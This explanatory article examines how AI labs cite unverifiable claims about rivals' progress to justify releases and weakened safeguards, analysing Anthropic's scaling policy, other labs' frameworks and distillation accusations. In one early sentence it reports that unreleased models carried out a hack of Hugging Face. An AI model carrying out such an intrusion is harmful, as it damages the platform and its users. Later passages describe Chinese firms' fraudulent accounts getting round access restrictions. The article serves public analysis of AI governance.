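# Unverifiable claims about competitors' progress as justification for AI lab decisions

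## What labs claim about rivals and why outsiders cannot check it

The few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems compete for customers, researchers and computer chips. When one of them releases a model fast, loosens a safeguard or declines to pause, it sometimes justifies the decision by citing the progress of a competitor, often a Chinese one. The company argues that the competitor can already do the same thing, soon will, or intends to, so by holding back it would lose its lead without making anyone safer. It often doesn't show its evidence, and regulators, journalists and customers then have to decide how far to believe it.

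In this field, a lab is a company that develops AI models, such as OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) or the Chinese company DeepSeek. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. The big American labs mostly sell access to their best models but keep the weights, which are the trained parameters, to themselves. Most Chinese labs let anyone download theirs, as the research and careers organisation 80,000 Hours points out. Models released this way are called open-weight, and outsiders with enough hardware can run and measure them without asking permission.

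Outsiders cannot test a model that a lab has not released. The public frontier is the best model outsiders can use or test, and the internal frontier is the best model that exists inside any lab. It is hard to say how far apart they are. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with the labs' internal debates, who say that both companies hold unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sell. These people are anonymous, and "far more powerful" is not a measurement. Some of the evidence is public, though. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and unreleased models carried out the hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

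Labs face little pressure to reveal the gap between their internal and public models. The public learns what a model can do at about the time it goes on sale, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) notes that it is unclear whether labs assess the models they use internally in the same way as the ones they release. Regulators have little more information. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes a circular problem in which regulators need information to oversee labs but can compel labs to provide it only through oversight. The gap may also grow. In the interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer about what labs will do with models that can carry out AI research. Half of them expected labs to keep such models internal, and only 20% expected a public release.

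The lag between two developers is the time between one reaching a given capability and the other reaching the same one. Outsiders can only date it from releases, so they can misjudge how far ahead a lab is. Suppose one lab finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a second lab finishes and releases an equally capable model in July. Outsiders would see a lag of three months, when it was actually six.

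### Four kinds of claim

A private-knowledge claim is a lab's statement about a rival that rests on evidence the lab has not shown. How such a claim could be tested depends on its subject.

A claim may be about the rival's present capability. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in November 2026 that the leading American labs are usually a few months apart at most, and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). People outside the labs make similar claims. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as putting the lead at "six to nine months", and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as saying China is "just nanoseconds behind the US". Both men pushed to loosen limits on Nvidia's foreign sales, which seems inconsistent with the urgency of their claims.

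A timeline claim is a prediction of when a rival will reach some capability. In April 2026 Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into software. Wendi Whitmore of the security firm Palo Alto Networks said that month that a model with similar capabilities was weeks or months away, according to Axios' *OpenAI plans new product for cybersecurity use* (2026). Glitchwire's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-5.5-Cyber*, a weaker source, reports that Anthropic estimated other labs would catch up in six to eighteen months.

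Claims about intentions are harder to pin down. Marc Andreessen, the venture capitalist, used one against AI safety regulation: the greatest risk of AI, he wrote, is that China wins global dominance. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* sets that essay beside a full-page newspaper advertisement in which the head of Scale AI, a data supplier to the labs, told the new president that America must win "the AI War". Whether China is running the race in question is in dispute. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* calls the story powerful but misleading, and argues that Chinese strategy puts long-term development goals first. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.)

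Labs also make claims about rivals' resources and conduct, most often about their chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power. The next most common claims are about copying. American labs accuse Chinese labs of large-scale distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one.

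A single sentence can contain several of these claims. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in part because authoritarian states must not build AI first. That reason holds only if those states are trying to build it (an intention), have the chips (a resource) and could get there before the pausing country resumes (a timeline). Evidence for one of these claims does not support the others, so it helps to separate them before arguing about any of them.

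### Where the knowledge comes from

Some of what sounds like inside knowledge is ordinary expertise. When Amodei told ChinaTalk that people had misread DeepSeek's cheap model, he cited his position as one of the people developing the technology. But his argument was that costs had been falling for years, which anyone can look up. A lab can get private knowledge about a rival through only a few channels.

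**Hires.** Researchers often move between labs. Amodei was vice president of research at OpenAI and worked at Google Brain before that, according to the introduction in The Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). A new hire knows first-hand what their old employer could do when they left. But that knowledge soon becomes outdated in a field where a few months separate the leaders, and the hire probably owes the old employer confidentiality.

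Labs can learn about rivals through rumour, recruitment and press leaks, but all three can mislead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* describes ideas drifting out of San Francisco house parties. Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned both insiders who leak milestones and a culture of boasting, which biases rumours upward. Labs can also use recruitment to send signals deliberately. Amodei asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a candidate may have praised a practice only to get hired, giving the other company a false impression. Press leaks can be factually correct but misinterpreted. In *Inside OpenAI's Rocky Path to GPT-5*, Palazzolo and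 Woo read OpenAI's trouble with one model as a sign of slowing progress across the industry, though they added that researchers expected a newer training method to help. But by September 2026, Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer.

**Investors and suppliers.** A rival's investors have seen its pitch, but its executives wrote that pitch to raise money. Suppliers have firmer evidence because they know what the rival ordered. *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, which uses hardware schedules to work out when each lab can serve its next size of model, notes that Oracle, an American cloud company, rents top chips to China's Tencent and that Google supplies its own AI chips to a competitor. But it is hard to infer a lab's capabilities from its chips. 80,000 Hours reports that researchers would put China about 13 months behind based on computing power alone,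 while the measured lag is about half that.

A lab that sells access to its model logs what each account sends. Anthropic says that Alibaba exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, and Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites an Anthropic report of more than 180 million messages from five Chinese firms in five months. Such logs are about the best private evidence a lab can have, because they record conduct first-hand. But the lab still has to infer which company is behind the accounts, and the logs cannot show how good the copying firm's next model is.

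**Government briefings.** Intelligence services can learn things that no company can. But an official may know less about an American rival than the lab does, because regulators can find out little for themselves. A lab can also seldom repeat a classified briefing or question its source.

How far each channel can carry each kind of claim follows roughly from the way it works:

| Channel (rough judgement, not a measurement) | Present capability | Timeline | Intentions | Conduct and resources |
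|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hires from the rival | Good for a few months | Fair; plans slip | Fair, for what leaders told staff | Good |
| Rumour and leaks | Weak | Weak | Weak | Fair if several people report it independently |
| Investors and suppliers | Weak | Fair for hardware dates | Weak | Good on computing power |
| The lab's own logs | Very little | Very little | Weak | Good on copying |
| Government briefings | Varies | Varies | Fair at best | Often good on chips and smuggling |

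Timelines come out badly in every row, and they are what labs lean on when the question is whether to release.

### Why nobody outside can check

In a hypothetical case, Lab A has a strong model that it has not released. It says, "Lab B will match our unreleased model within six months, so we must release now," but gives no evidence.

If Lab A says that Lab B will match it within six months, an outsider who tries to check the claim faces four obstacles. Lab A may have heard it from a former Lab B engineer whom it will not name. The engineer may have described a training method that is unpublished. The six months have not passed, and "match" is undefined, so it is unclear what result would confirm the claim.

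Secret sources, future dates and vague wording all make claims about rivals hard to check, but only vague wording is a fault in the claim itself. A secret source can be honest, and every forecast is about the future. But if Lab A claims that Lab B will "match" it, no outcome can prove the claim wrong, because Lab A can decide afterwards what "match" meant. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without penalty and the hearer cannot check, and a vague claim remains cheap talk even after its deadline. *The Free World Must Prevail*, from Situational Awareness, says that China has a clear path to being competitive "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", but gives no date and no way to tell whether the CCP has woken up. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) rightly asks which capabilities Amodei means when he talks of a Chinese lead, how large the lead would be,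 and how long it would last.

Labs have decent reasons for the secrecy, most obviously to protect their sources. Lab A's engineer could lose their career or be sued, and reporters such as Mills withhold names for the same reason.

Security is another reason outsiders cannot check these claims. A lab that explains exactly how it detected a copying campaign helps the people behind the next one avoid detection. Hindustan Times describes an exploit, found in August 2026, that gave Chinese firms access to the reasoning American models produce as they solve problems. Publishing the details before fixing the vulnerability would presumably have led to further exploitation.

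Trade secrets cover much of the rest. Anthropic once had to argue that human research, not help from its own AI, explained a gain in its progress. thezvi's *Claude Mythos #3* quotes the company calling its most direct evidence the piece it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were research-sensitive. Anthropic's claim was about its own progress, but claims about rivals face the same problem. Anthropic showed more to external reviewers, who see confidential material and report publicly on whether it supports the lab's conclusion. Even so, thezvi writes that the evaluators now working inside labs have not had the full employee-like access the labs promised, because the labs have intellectual property to protect.

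Competition law is the least obvious reason, because rivals who share release plans or agree to slow down can look like a cartel. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) reports concern about this inside the labs and quotes Anthropic asking regulators for guidance. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging". Asking the authorities first takes months, according to Just Security, which also notes that the Frontier Model Forum, through which big labs share safety information, does not include SpaceXAI or any startups. The legal site Lawfare has proposed safe harbours, which would legally protect labs that share information in good faith for safety. These obstacles explain why a lab cannot simply ask a rival about its progress, but they seem a much weaker reason for withholding the lab's own evidence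 from an independent reviewer, who is not a competitor.

### Restating the claim

The need for secrecy can justify withholding evidence but not a probability, since a lab can say how likely it thinks something is without revealing how it knows. The first step in assessing a claim based on private knowledge is therefore to rewrite it with a named rival, a measurable capability, a date and a probability. An outsider can draft this version and ask the lab to correct it.

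The word "match" in Lab A's claim is hard to define. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) recounts that some sceptics of Mythos pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on par with it on a range of cybersecurity tests. Whether that counts as matching depends on whether the tests capture what made Mythos dangerous, which should be settled before the result comes in. Lab A also has to say whether Lab B must release the model, which outsiders can see, or merely have it. If Lab A gives a separate probability that Lab B has such a model in-house, it cannot be lower than the probability of a release, because Lab B must have a model before it can release it.

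One more thing has to go in, which is what Lab A itself does in the meantime. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that a decision about slowing down turns on what the gap would look like if the leader slowed, and today's gap does not answer that. If Lab A releases now, Lab B can train on its outputs and may catch up sooner. The forecast therefore needs a figure for each choice. With invented numbers, it might read:

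> This claim is dated 1 March 2027. Lab A's unreleased model scores 60% on Test T today. The probability that Lab B will release a model by 1 September 2027 that scores at least as high is 70% if Lab A holds its model back and 80% if Lab A releases it now. An outside tester runs both models under the same conditions.

By September everyone will know whether Lab B did it. One miss would not prove Lab A wrong, because a lab that forecasts at 70% expects to miss three times in ten. But with a series of such forecasts, outsiders could judge whether Lab A's figures can be trusted.

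The same treatment works for the other kinds of claim, though more easily for some than others. "Alibaba exchanged 151 million messages with Claude in three months" already includes a name, a quantity and a period. A claim about intention has to be restated as something observable. For example, "China is racing to AGI" could become a forecast that a named Chinese lab will spend more than a stated sum on a single training run by a stated date. That forecast doesn't fully capture the original claim, because a lab can spend the money for other reasons.

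What remains is to write down the decision, and to do it on the same day, before anyone knows the outcome:

> On 1 March 2027, Lab A decided to release its model immediately instead of doing four more months of safety testing. Lab B's progress matters because Lab A believes waiting reduces harm only while no equal model is on the market. Lab A would have waited if its 70% estimate had been below 40%. It will review the decision on 1 September 2027.

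A critic can use the 40% threshold to work out how wrong Lab A's estimate would have to be to change its decision, and so whether the secret evidence is worth arguing over. If Lab A replies that it would have released at any probability, then Lab B was not the reason for the release.

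## Company rules that let rivals' progress change safeguards

Several labs' safety policies describe in general terms how a rival's progress would alter the lab's own duties. These policies are voluntary documents that list the dangers a lab tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Labs don't usually publish how probable a rival's progress must be to change their decisions. Anthropic's clauses on rivals are the most detailed.

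Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. In early November the company was considering another update, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Version 3.4's appendix "Commitments Related to Competitors" describes three situations and what Anthropic would do in each. Two of them concern models Anthropic calls "highly capable".

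A model counts as highly capable once Anthropic concludes that it crosses a threshold for automating AI research. The threshold is met if Anthropic's models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. It is also met if progress accelerates dramatically. For that, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the rate it would see without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation must also plausibly explain much of the doubling. Doubling the rate takes more than doubling the gain, because gains in AI multiply. In Anthropic's example, normal progress brings three times the computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, two such gains fit into the same time, for an 81-fold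 gain.

### When Anthropic must delay

If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will imminently have one, and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model", it must have a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will delay development and deployment as long as necessary to get one. This duty lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead.

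Anthropic also commits to delay if its rivals are careful. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or will soon have, a highly capable model can make a strong argument of the same kind, Anthropic will hold back its own models until its overall protection matches or exceeds what it can tell of theirs. The remaining commitment is weaker. If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

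These commitments leave out the case labs talk about most, in which a careless rival is close behind:

| What Anthropic has evidence of | Duty to delay |
|---|---|
| No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Yes, until Anthropic has a strong safety argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Every rival at or near that level can show it has contained the risk | Yes, until Anthropic matches their protection |
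| At least one rival at or near that level cannot show this | None |
| Too little to tell which case applies | None spelled out; Anthropic uses its "best judgment" |

Anthropic expects the last row to be common. It admits that in many cases it "will not have enough information" to know whether a scenario applies. The lead commitment, for example, requires evidence that no rival has a strong model. A single release can prove that a rival has one, but nothing comparable can prove that none does, because labs keep their best models to themselves.

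The number of rivals makes it harder still. Suppose Anthropic has five, and thinks each has a 10% chance of building a highly capable model soon. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of them succeeds is 0.9 multiplied by itself five times, or 59%. That is hardly clear evidence, even though Anthropic would be right to call each rival's success unlikely. To be 90% sure that nobody is close, it would have to put each rival at about 2%. (Labs share ideas and suppliers, so their chances probably rise and fall together, which would make the 59% somewhat higher.)

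If it is unclear whether a rival is close, Anthropic can therefore go ahead, because anyone who wants to invoke the duty to delay has to show that no rival is close. A delay is also easier to end than to start, because starting one requires clear evidence, while ending one requires only a change in what Anthropic believes. A plausible rumour about a rival's unreleased model might be enough to cause that change.

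The policy doesn't say how many months count as "soon" or as a "significant lead", so both terms are vague in the same way as "match" in Lab A's claim. Amodei estimates that the leading American labs are at most a few months apart. If "soon" covers a few months, the lead commitment cannot bind Anthropic until the gap grows well beyond that.

Even when the commitment does bind, it can delay Anthropic only while the company's lead is "significant." If a lab with a four-month lead stops and its rivals continue at the same pace, the lead is gone after four months, and it stops being "significant" sooner than that. So the commitment can never require Anthropic to fall behind, and it doesn't protect safety work that takes longer than the lead.

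Anthropic can still pause for other reasons. In the same appendix, it writes that it "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the commitments do not cover. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had clarified this in April, after readers of the February text raised questions, and that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. This is a useful statement of intent, but it creates no obligation, because a company can always choose to stop.

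### November 2026

The lead commitment may already be half triggered. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share sale to say it had met the research-automation threshold. It based this finding on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", according to the filing as quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author. Zinner points out that this is consistent with the safety document Anthropic had published a day earlier, which said the company did not consider Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

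The commitment covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", so it could apply if Anthropic expects future models to meet the threshold. But Anthropic does not specify in the filing which models it has in mind or when it expects them. If they are imminent, whether Anthropic has a duty to delay depends entirely on what it believes about its rivals.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, considered whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold before the company gave its own answer. It had read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner writes that METR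 calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who took her colleagues' findings to mean that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that it had not done so by July. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but a duty to delay could depend on it.

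Anthropic has also changed the threshold. In February 2026 the threshold was a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April the company specified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, not researchers' productivity. In July it added that a steady or slowing pace of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools. Anthropic says the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", which is plausible, and it logged each change publicly. But each revision changes when the commitments about competitors begin to apply.

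Anthropic then slowed down somewhat. On 30 November Amodei announced in a post that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. It had also recently paused general release of new frontier models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had undertaken it "proactively", so the company seems to have used its general freedom to pause rather than acted on the lead commitment. This is evidence against critics' expectation that Anthropic will never slow down without a firm duty to do so. The company also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new model to improve later ones, though Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post.

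### Marginal risk

Under Anthropic's policy, rivals can also affect a decision through marginal risk, which is the risk a lab's model adds beyond the risk other developers' models already pose. A lab that relies on marginal risk argues that its own model is acceptable because most of the danger would exist without it.

The argument can be true for every lab and still lead to a bad result. Suppose five labs each add 2 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, for a total of about 10%. Each can truthfully say that if it alone stopped, four-fifths of the risk would remain. If all five go ahead for that reason, the risk stays at about 10%, even if they all think that is far too high.

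Anthropic's definition refers to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but some of those risks may not be unavoidable. If a rival trains on Claude's outputs, part of the risk from that rival's model comes from Anthropic's own release, and Anthropic could have avoided it.

Anthropic accepts some obligations when it argues this way. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models and explains why it thinks the benefits justify them. It promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even when its own contribution is small. If Anthropic has determined that the risk from AI systems across the industry is high, and is relying partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, the report must set out what Anthropic knows about how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', now and in future, and how the comparison affected its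 assessment. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and push for regulation.

Approval normally comes from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. The Trust, which helps govern the company, is a real check, though perhaps not a final one. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. An argument that rests "partly" on rivals requires the competitive analysis, but unless its role is "major", the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve the report alone.

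The public may not see much of the analysis. Anthropic can redact material for legal reasons or to protect intellectual property, public safety or privacy, among other reasons. It must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly. An analysis of competitors could easily contain sources and trade secrets, so Anthropic seems likely to redact it.

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a Risk Report covers highly capable models and its redactions are so extensive that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully assess the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges whether the redactions are that extensive. A decision can therefore rest on claims about rivals without requiring a review if the models fall below the threshold or the redactions are light, though the Trust can request one at any time. The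 reviewer sees everything except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights, and comments publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

Anthropic probably hasn't yet had to publish a competitive analysis. The rule applies only once the company judges industry-wide risk to be high, and its August 2026 report rated the catastrophic risk from its own models as low. The case on misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) consists of eight claims about the company's models, safeguards and threat analysis, none of them about a competitor. Nobody outside Anthropic knows how specific a competitive analysis would be about what the company knows.

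METR's work gives some idea of how redaction would go. Alongside its review, METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on internal data and interviews. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the redacted material would risk giving others a roadmap. He may be right, but his argument depends on what rivals do not yet know and could use, which is another claim about rivals that outsiders cannot check.

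### How the default changed

When Anthropic first published the policy in September 2023, rivals barely figured in it. The policy set out levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. A footnote allowed for an "extreme emergency", in which a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was scaling up so recklessly that it was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe, and AI would help in the defence. Anthropic could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in such an emergency, but only in consultation with governments and while making its case publicly as far as possible.

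In October 2024 Anthropic kept the main commitment but widened the exception, still in a footnote, to take account of marginal risk. The rival no longer had to be a rogue state, and catastrophe no longer had to be imminent. If another developer passed or was about to pass a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its safeguards because its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

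Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment in the February 2026 rewrite of its policy, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. The company argued that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and careful developers would lose the ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", but named no competitor or capability in the remark, which is quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

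Under the 2023 and 2024 versions of its policy, Anthropic had to hold back unless it could show that someone else was dangerous. Since 2026 it has been free to go ahead unless the evidence shows that no rival is near, or that all of them are careful. Uncertainty about a competitor, which used to keep the safeguard in place, now allows the company to proceed.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

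Other labs' policies also let rivals' actions change safeguards. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities at the levels OpenAI calls High or Critical, without comparable safeguards. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

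Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 is looser. The company argues that some safeguards do society little good unless every developer at that level adopts them, so its own adoption may depend on whether others follow. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of the same month builds the comparison with competitors into its thresholds instead of making an exception. A model reaches the serious levels only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome, so if a competitor's model already makes the same attack possible, Meta's model may never reach the threshold.

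| Policy | What changes the lab's duty | Standard of evidence | Who decides | What the lab must publish about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026: lead | No rival is near, so Anthropic must delay | "Clear evidence" to start; loss of belief in the lead to end | Anthropic | Nothing specific |
| Anthropic, July 2026: marginal risk | Others' models pose much of the risk anyway | None stated | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also board and Trust if it plays a major role | Competitive analysis, with redactions |
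| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Rigorous confirmation that this has happened | OpenAI's leadership, with advice from an internal safety group | The change, and information showing that its safeguards remain stronger |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protections | None stated | Internal governance bodies | Nothing specific |
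| Meta, February 2025 | Existing tools already make the same harm possible | Comparison with what is already available | Senior managers | Nothing specific |

OpenAI's 2025 clause is the strictest about evidence. It applies only to something a rival has already done, so a forecast that a Chinese lab will catch up in six months cannot trigger it, and outsiders can usually test a released model. Meta's clause is the easiest to overlook because the bar for Meta's own models rises as other labs release stronger ones, and Meta never has to announce an exception.

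All four policies in the table leave the judgement about a rival to the company, and none gives an outside body the power to reject it.

### Should a lab judge its own lead?

Anthropic has a serious case for conditional commitments. A careful lab that promises to stop alone could lose its influence and leave the overall danger about the same. Conditional promises might spread good practice, since a lab that commits to matching its rivals' protections gives those rivals some reason to show what protections they have. Anthropic also argues that public goals it can achieve will motivate its staff more than a rigid rule would. In Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member described the older approach as "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

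Critics answer that the commitments were meant to bind Anthropic. Zvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, included the loss of the unilateral commitments in a list of reasons to question what kind of company Anthropic is, which Zvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Amodei replied with his own list of costly choices, including supporting California's AI safety law, aggressively filtering biology questions and delaying Mythos. Zvi grants that these came at substantial cost. These choices are decent evidence that Anthropic will give up money for safety, but they don't show how it would judge a close question about its own lead.

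Anthropic has a strong incentive to conclude that it isn't ahead, because if it finds that it leads, it may have to hold back its most valuable product. Its theory of how it does good also gives it a reason to carry on. In his November essay, Amodei writes that Anthropic can do more to move other labs towards better practices when it is ahead, though he admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Calvin's list includes a stronger version, an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". People who believe that will find it hard to conclude that they can wait.

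The collective-action argument justifies making a duty depend on what rivals do, but it doesn't justify leaving "soon" undefined or letting the company the duty would constrain decide alone whether the condition holds. Anthropic could keep its approach and still define "soon" as a number of months, set the probability that counts as clear evidence, and have someone else apply both definitions. The choice matters beyond Anthropic because, according to GovAI, frameworks like this one have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

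Outsiders can at least check whether a lab describes its competitive position consistently. Anthropic now has shareholders and must tell them how it compares with its competitors. By Zvi's reading, Anthropic claims in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. If the company tells customers and investors that it is well ahead, it will have trouble explaining why it has no significant lead when it is deciding whether to delay.

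## What labs have disclosed about rivals

No lab appears to have voluntarily published enough for outsiders to check an accusation against a rival from start to finish. (Lawsuits have brought some internal documents to light, but the labs did not volunteer those.) Accusations of distillation come closest, because the accuser has its own logs to draw on. Labs have disclosed very different amounts about those records, and the simplest way to compare them is by what an outsider can do with each disclosure:

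| Level of disclosure | What the lab provides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | Only the claim | Decide whether to trust the lab |
| Assertion with numbers | Quantities and dates | Look for contradictions |
| Numbers with a method | An explanation of how it got the numbers | Judge whether the method could work |
| Data shown to a third party | The evidence, to a reviewer who reports publicly | Trust the reviewer instead of the lab |
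| Data anyone can test | The evidence itself, or a model to download | Repeat the test |

A claim at any level can be true. The levels differ in how much an outsider has to take on trust.

### OpenAI's case against DeepSeek

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step before it answers. That month OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence of distillation, which it suspected was by DeepSeek, but declined to give details. David Sacks, then the AI czar, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Just Security, but he didn't publish it either. The suspicion may have come from Microsoft's security researchers, who, Just Security reports, saw people allegedly tied to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data from OpenAI's models in 2024. Microsoft was a major investor in OpenAI,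 so it was not an independent source, and the public was left with a claim unsupported by published evidence.

In a memo to the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs, according to a Reuters report carried by The News. OpenAI released the memo on 12 February 2026, according to *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from FDD, a hawkish Washington think tank. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees developing ways around its access restrictions. In written testimony to the same committee, Yusuf Mahmood quotes the memo's description of the technique as "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines".

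The memo names a company and a kind of conduct, which is more than OpenAI offered in 2025. But it apparently describes how DeepSeek gained access and not how often, and OpenAI did not publish the accounts. An outsider can verify little more from this than from a bare assertion.

In September 2025, *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on R1 along with the company's exchanges with its reviewers. DeepSeek told them that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but conceded that it had trained the base model on web pages, some of which contained answers written by those models. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said afterwards that he could not be completely sure of DeepSeek's denial, but that other groups' attempts to repeat the work suggested the method was good enough without OpenAI's outputs.

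This denial covers only how DeepSeek built R1, whereas OpenAI's memo is largely about what DeepSeek did in the year after, so both companies could be telling the truth. Outsiders can't verify the denial either, because DeepSeek let anyone download R1 but did not release the data it was trained on.

### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic was the first of the two to publish numbers. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), released eleven days after OpenAI's memo, reports that three Chinese labs had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its response) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax and over 3.4 million to Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. It attributed about 150,000, or less than 1%, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

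Anthropic also said it identified the labs by comparing network addresses, request metadata, and the infrastructure behind the accounts, and that in some cases other companies confirmed seeing the same actors. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it checked the timing of the traffic against the company's public product roadmap. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

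Anthropic's post gives a number and only outlines the method behind it. The post describes the evidence but includes no logs, account lists or matched metadata, although Anthropic wrote that it was publishing to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome. The sample prompt in the post is an approximation.

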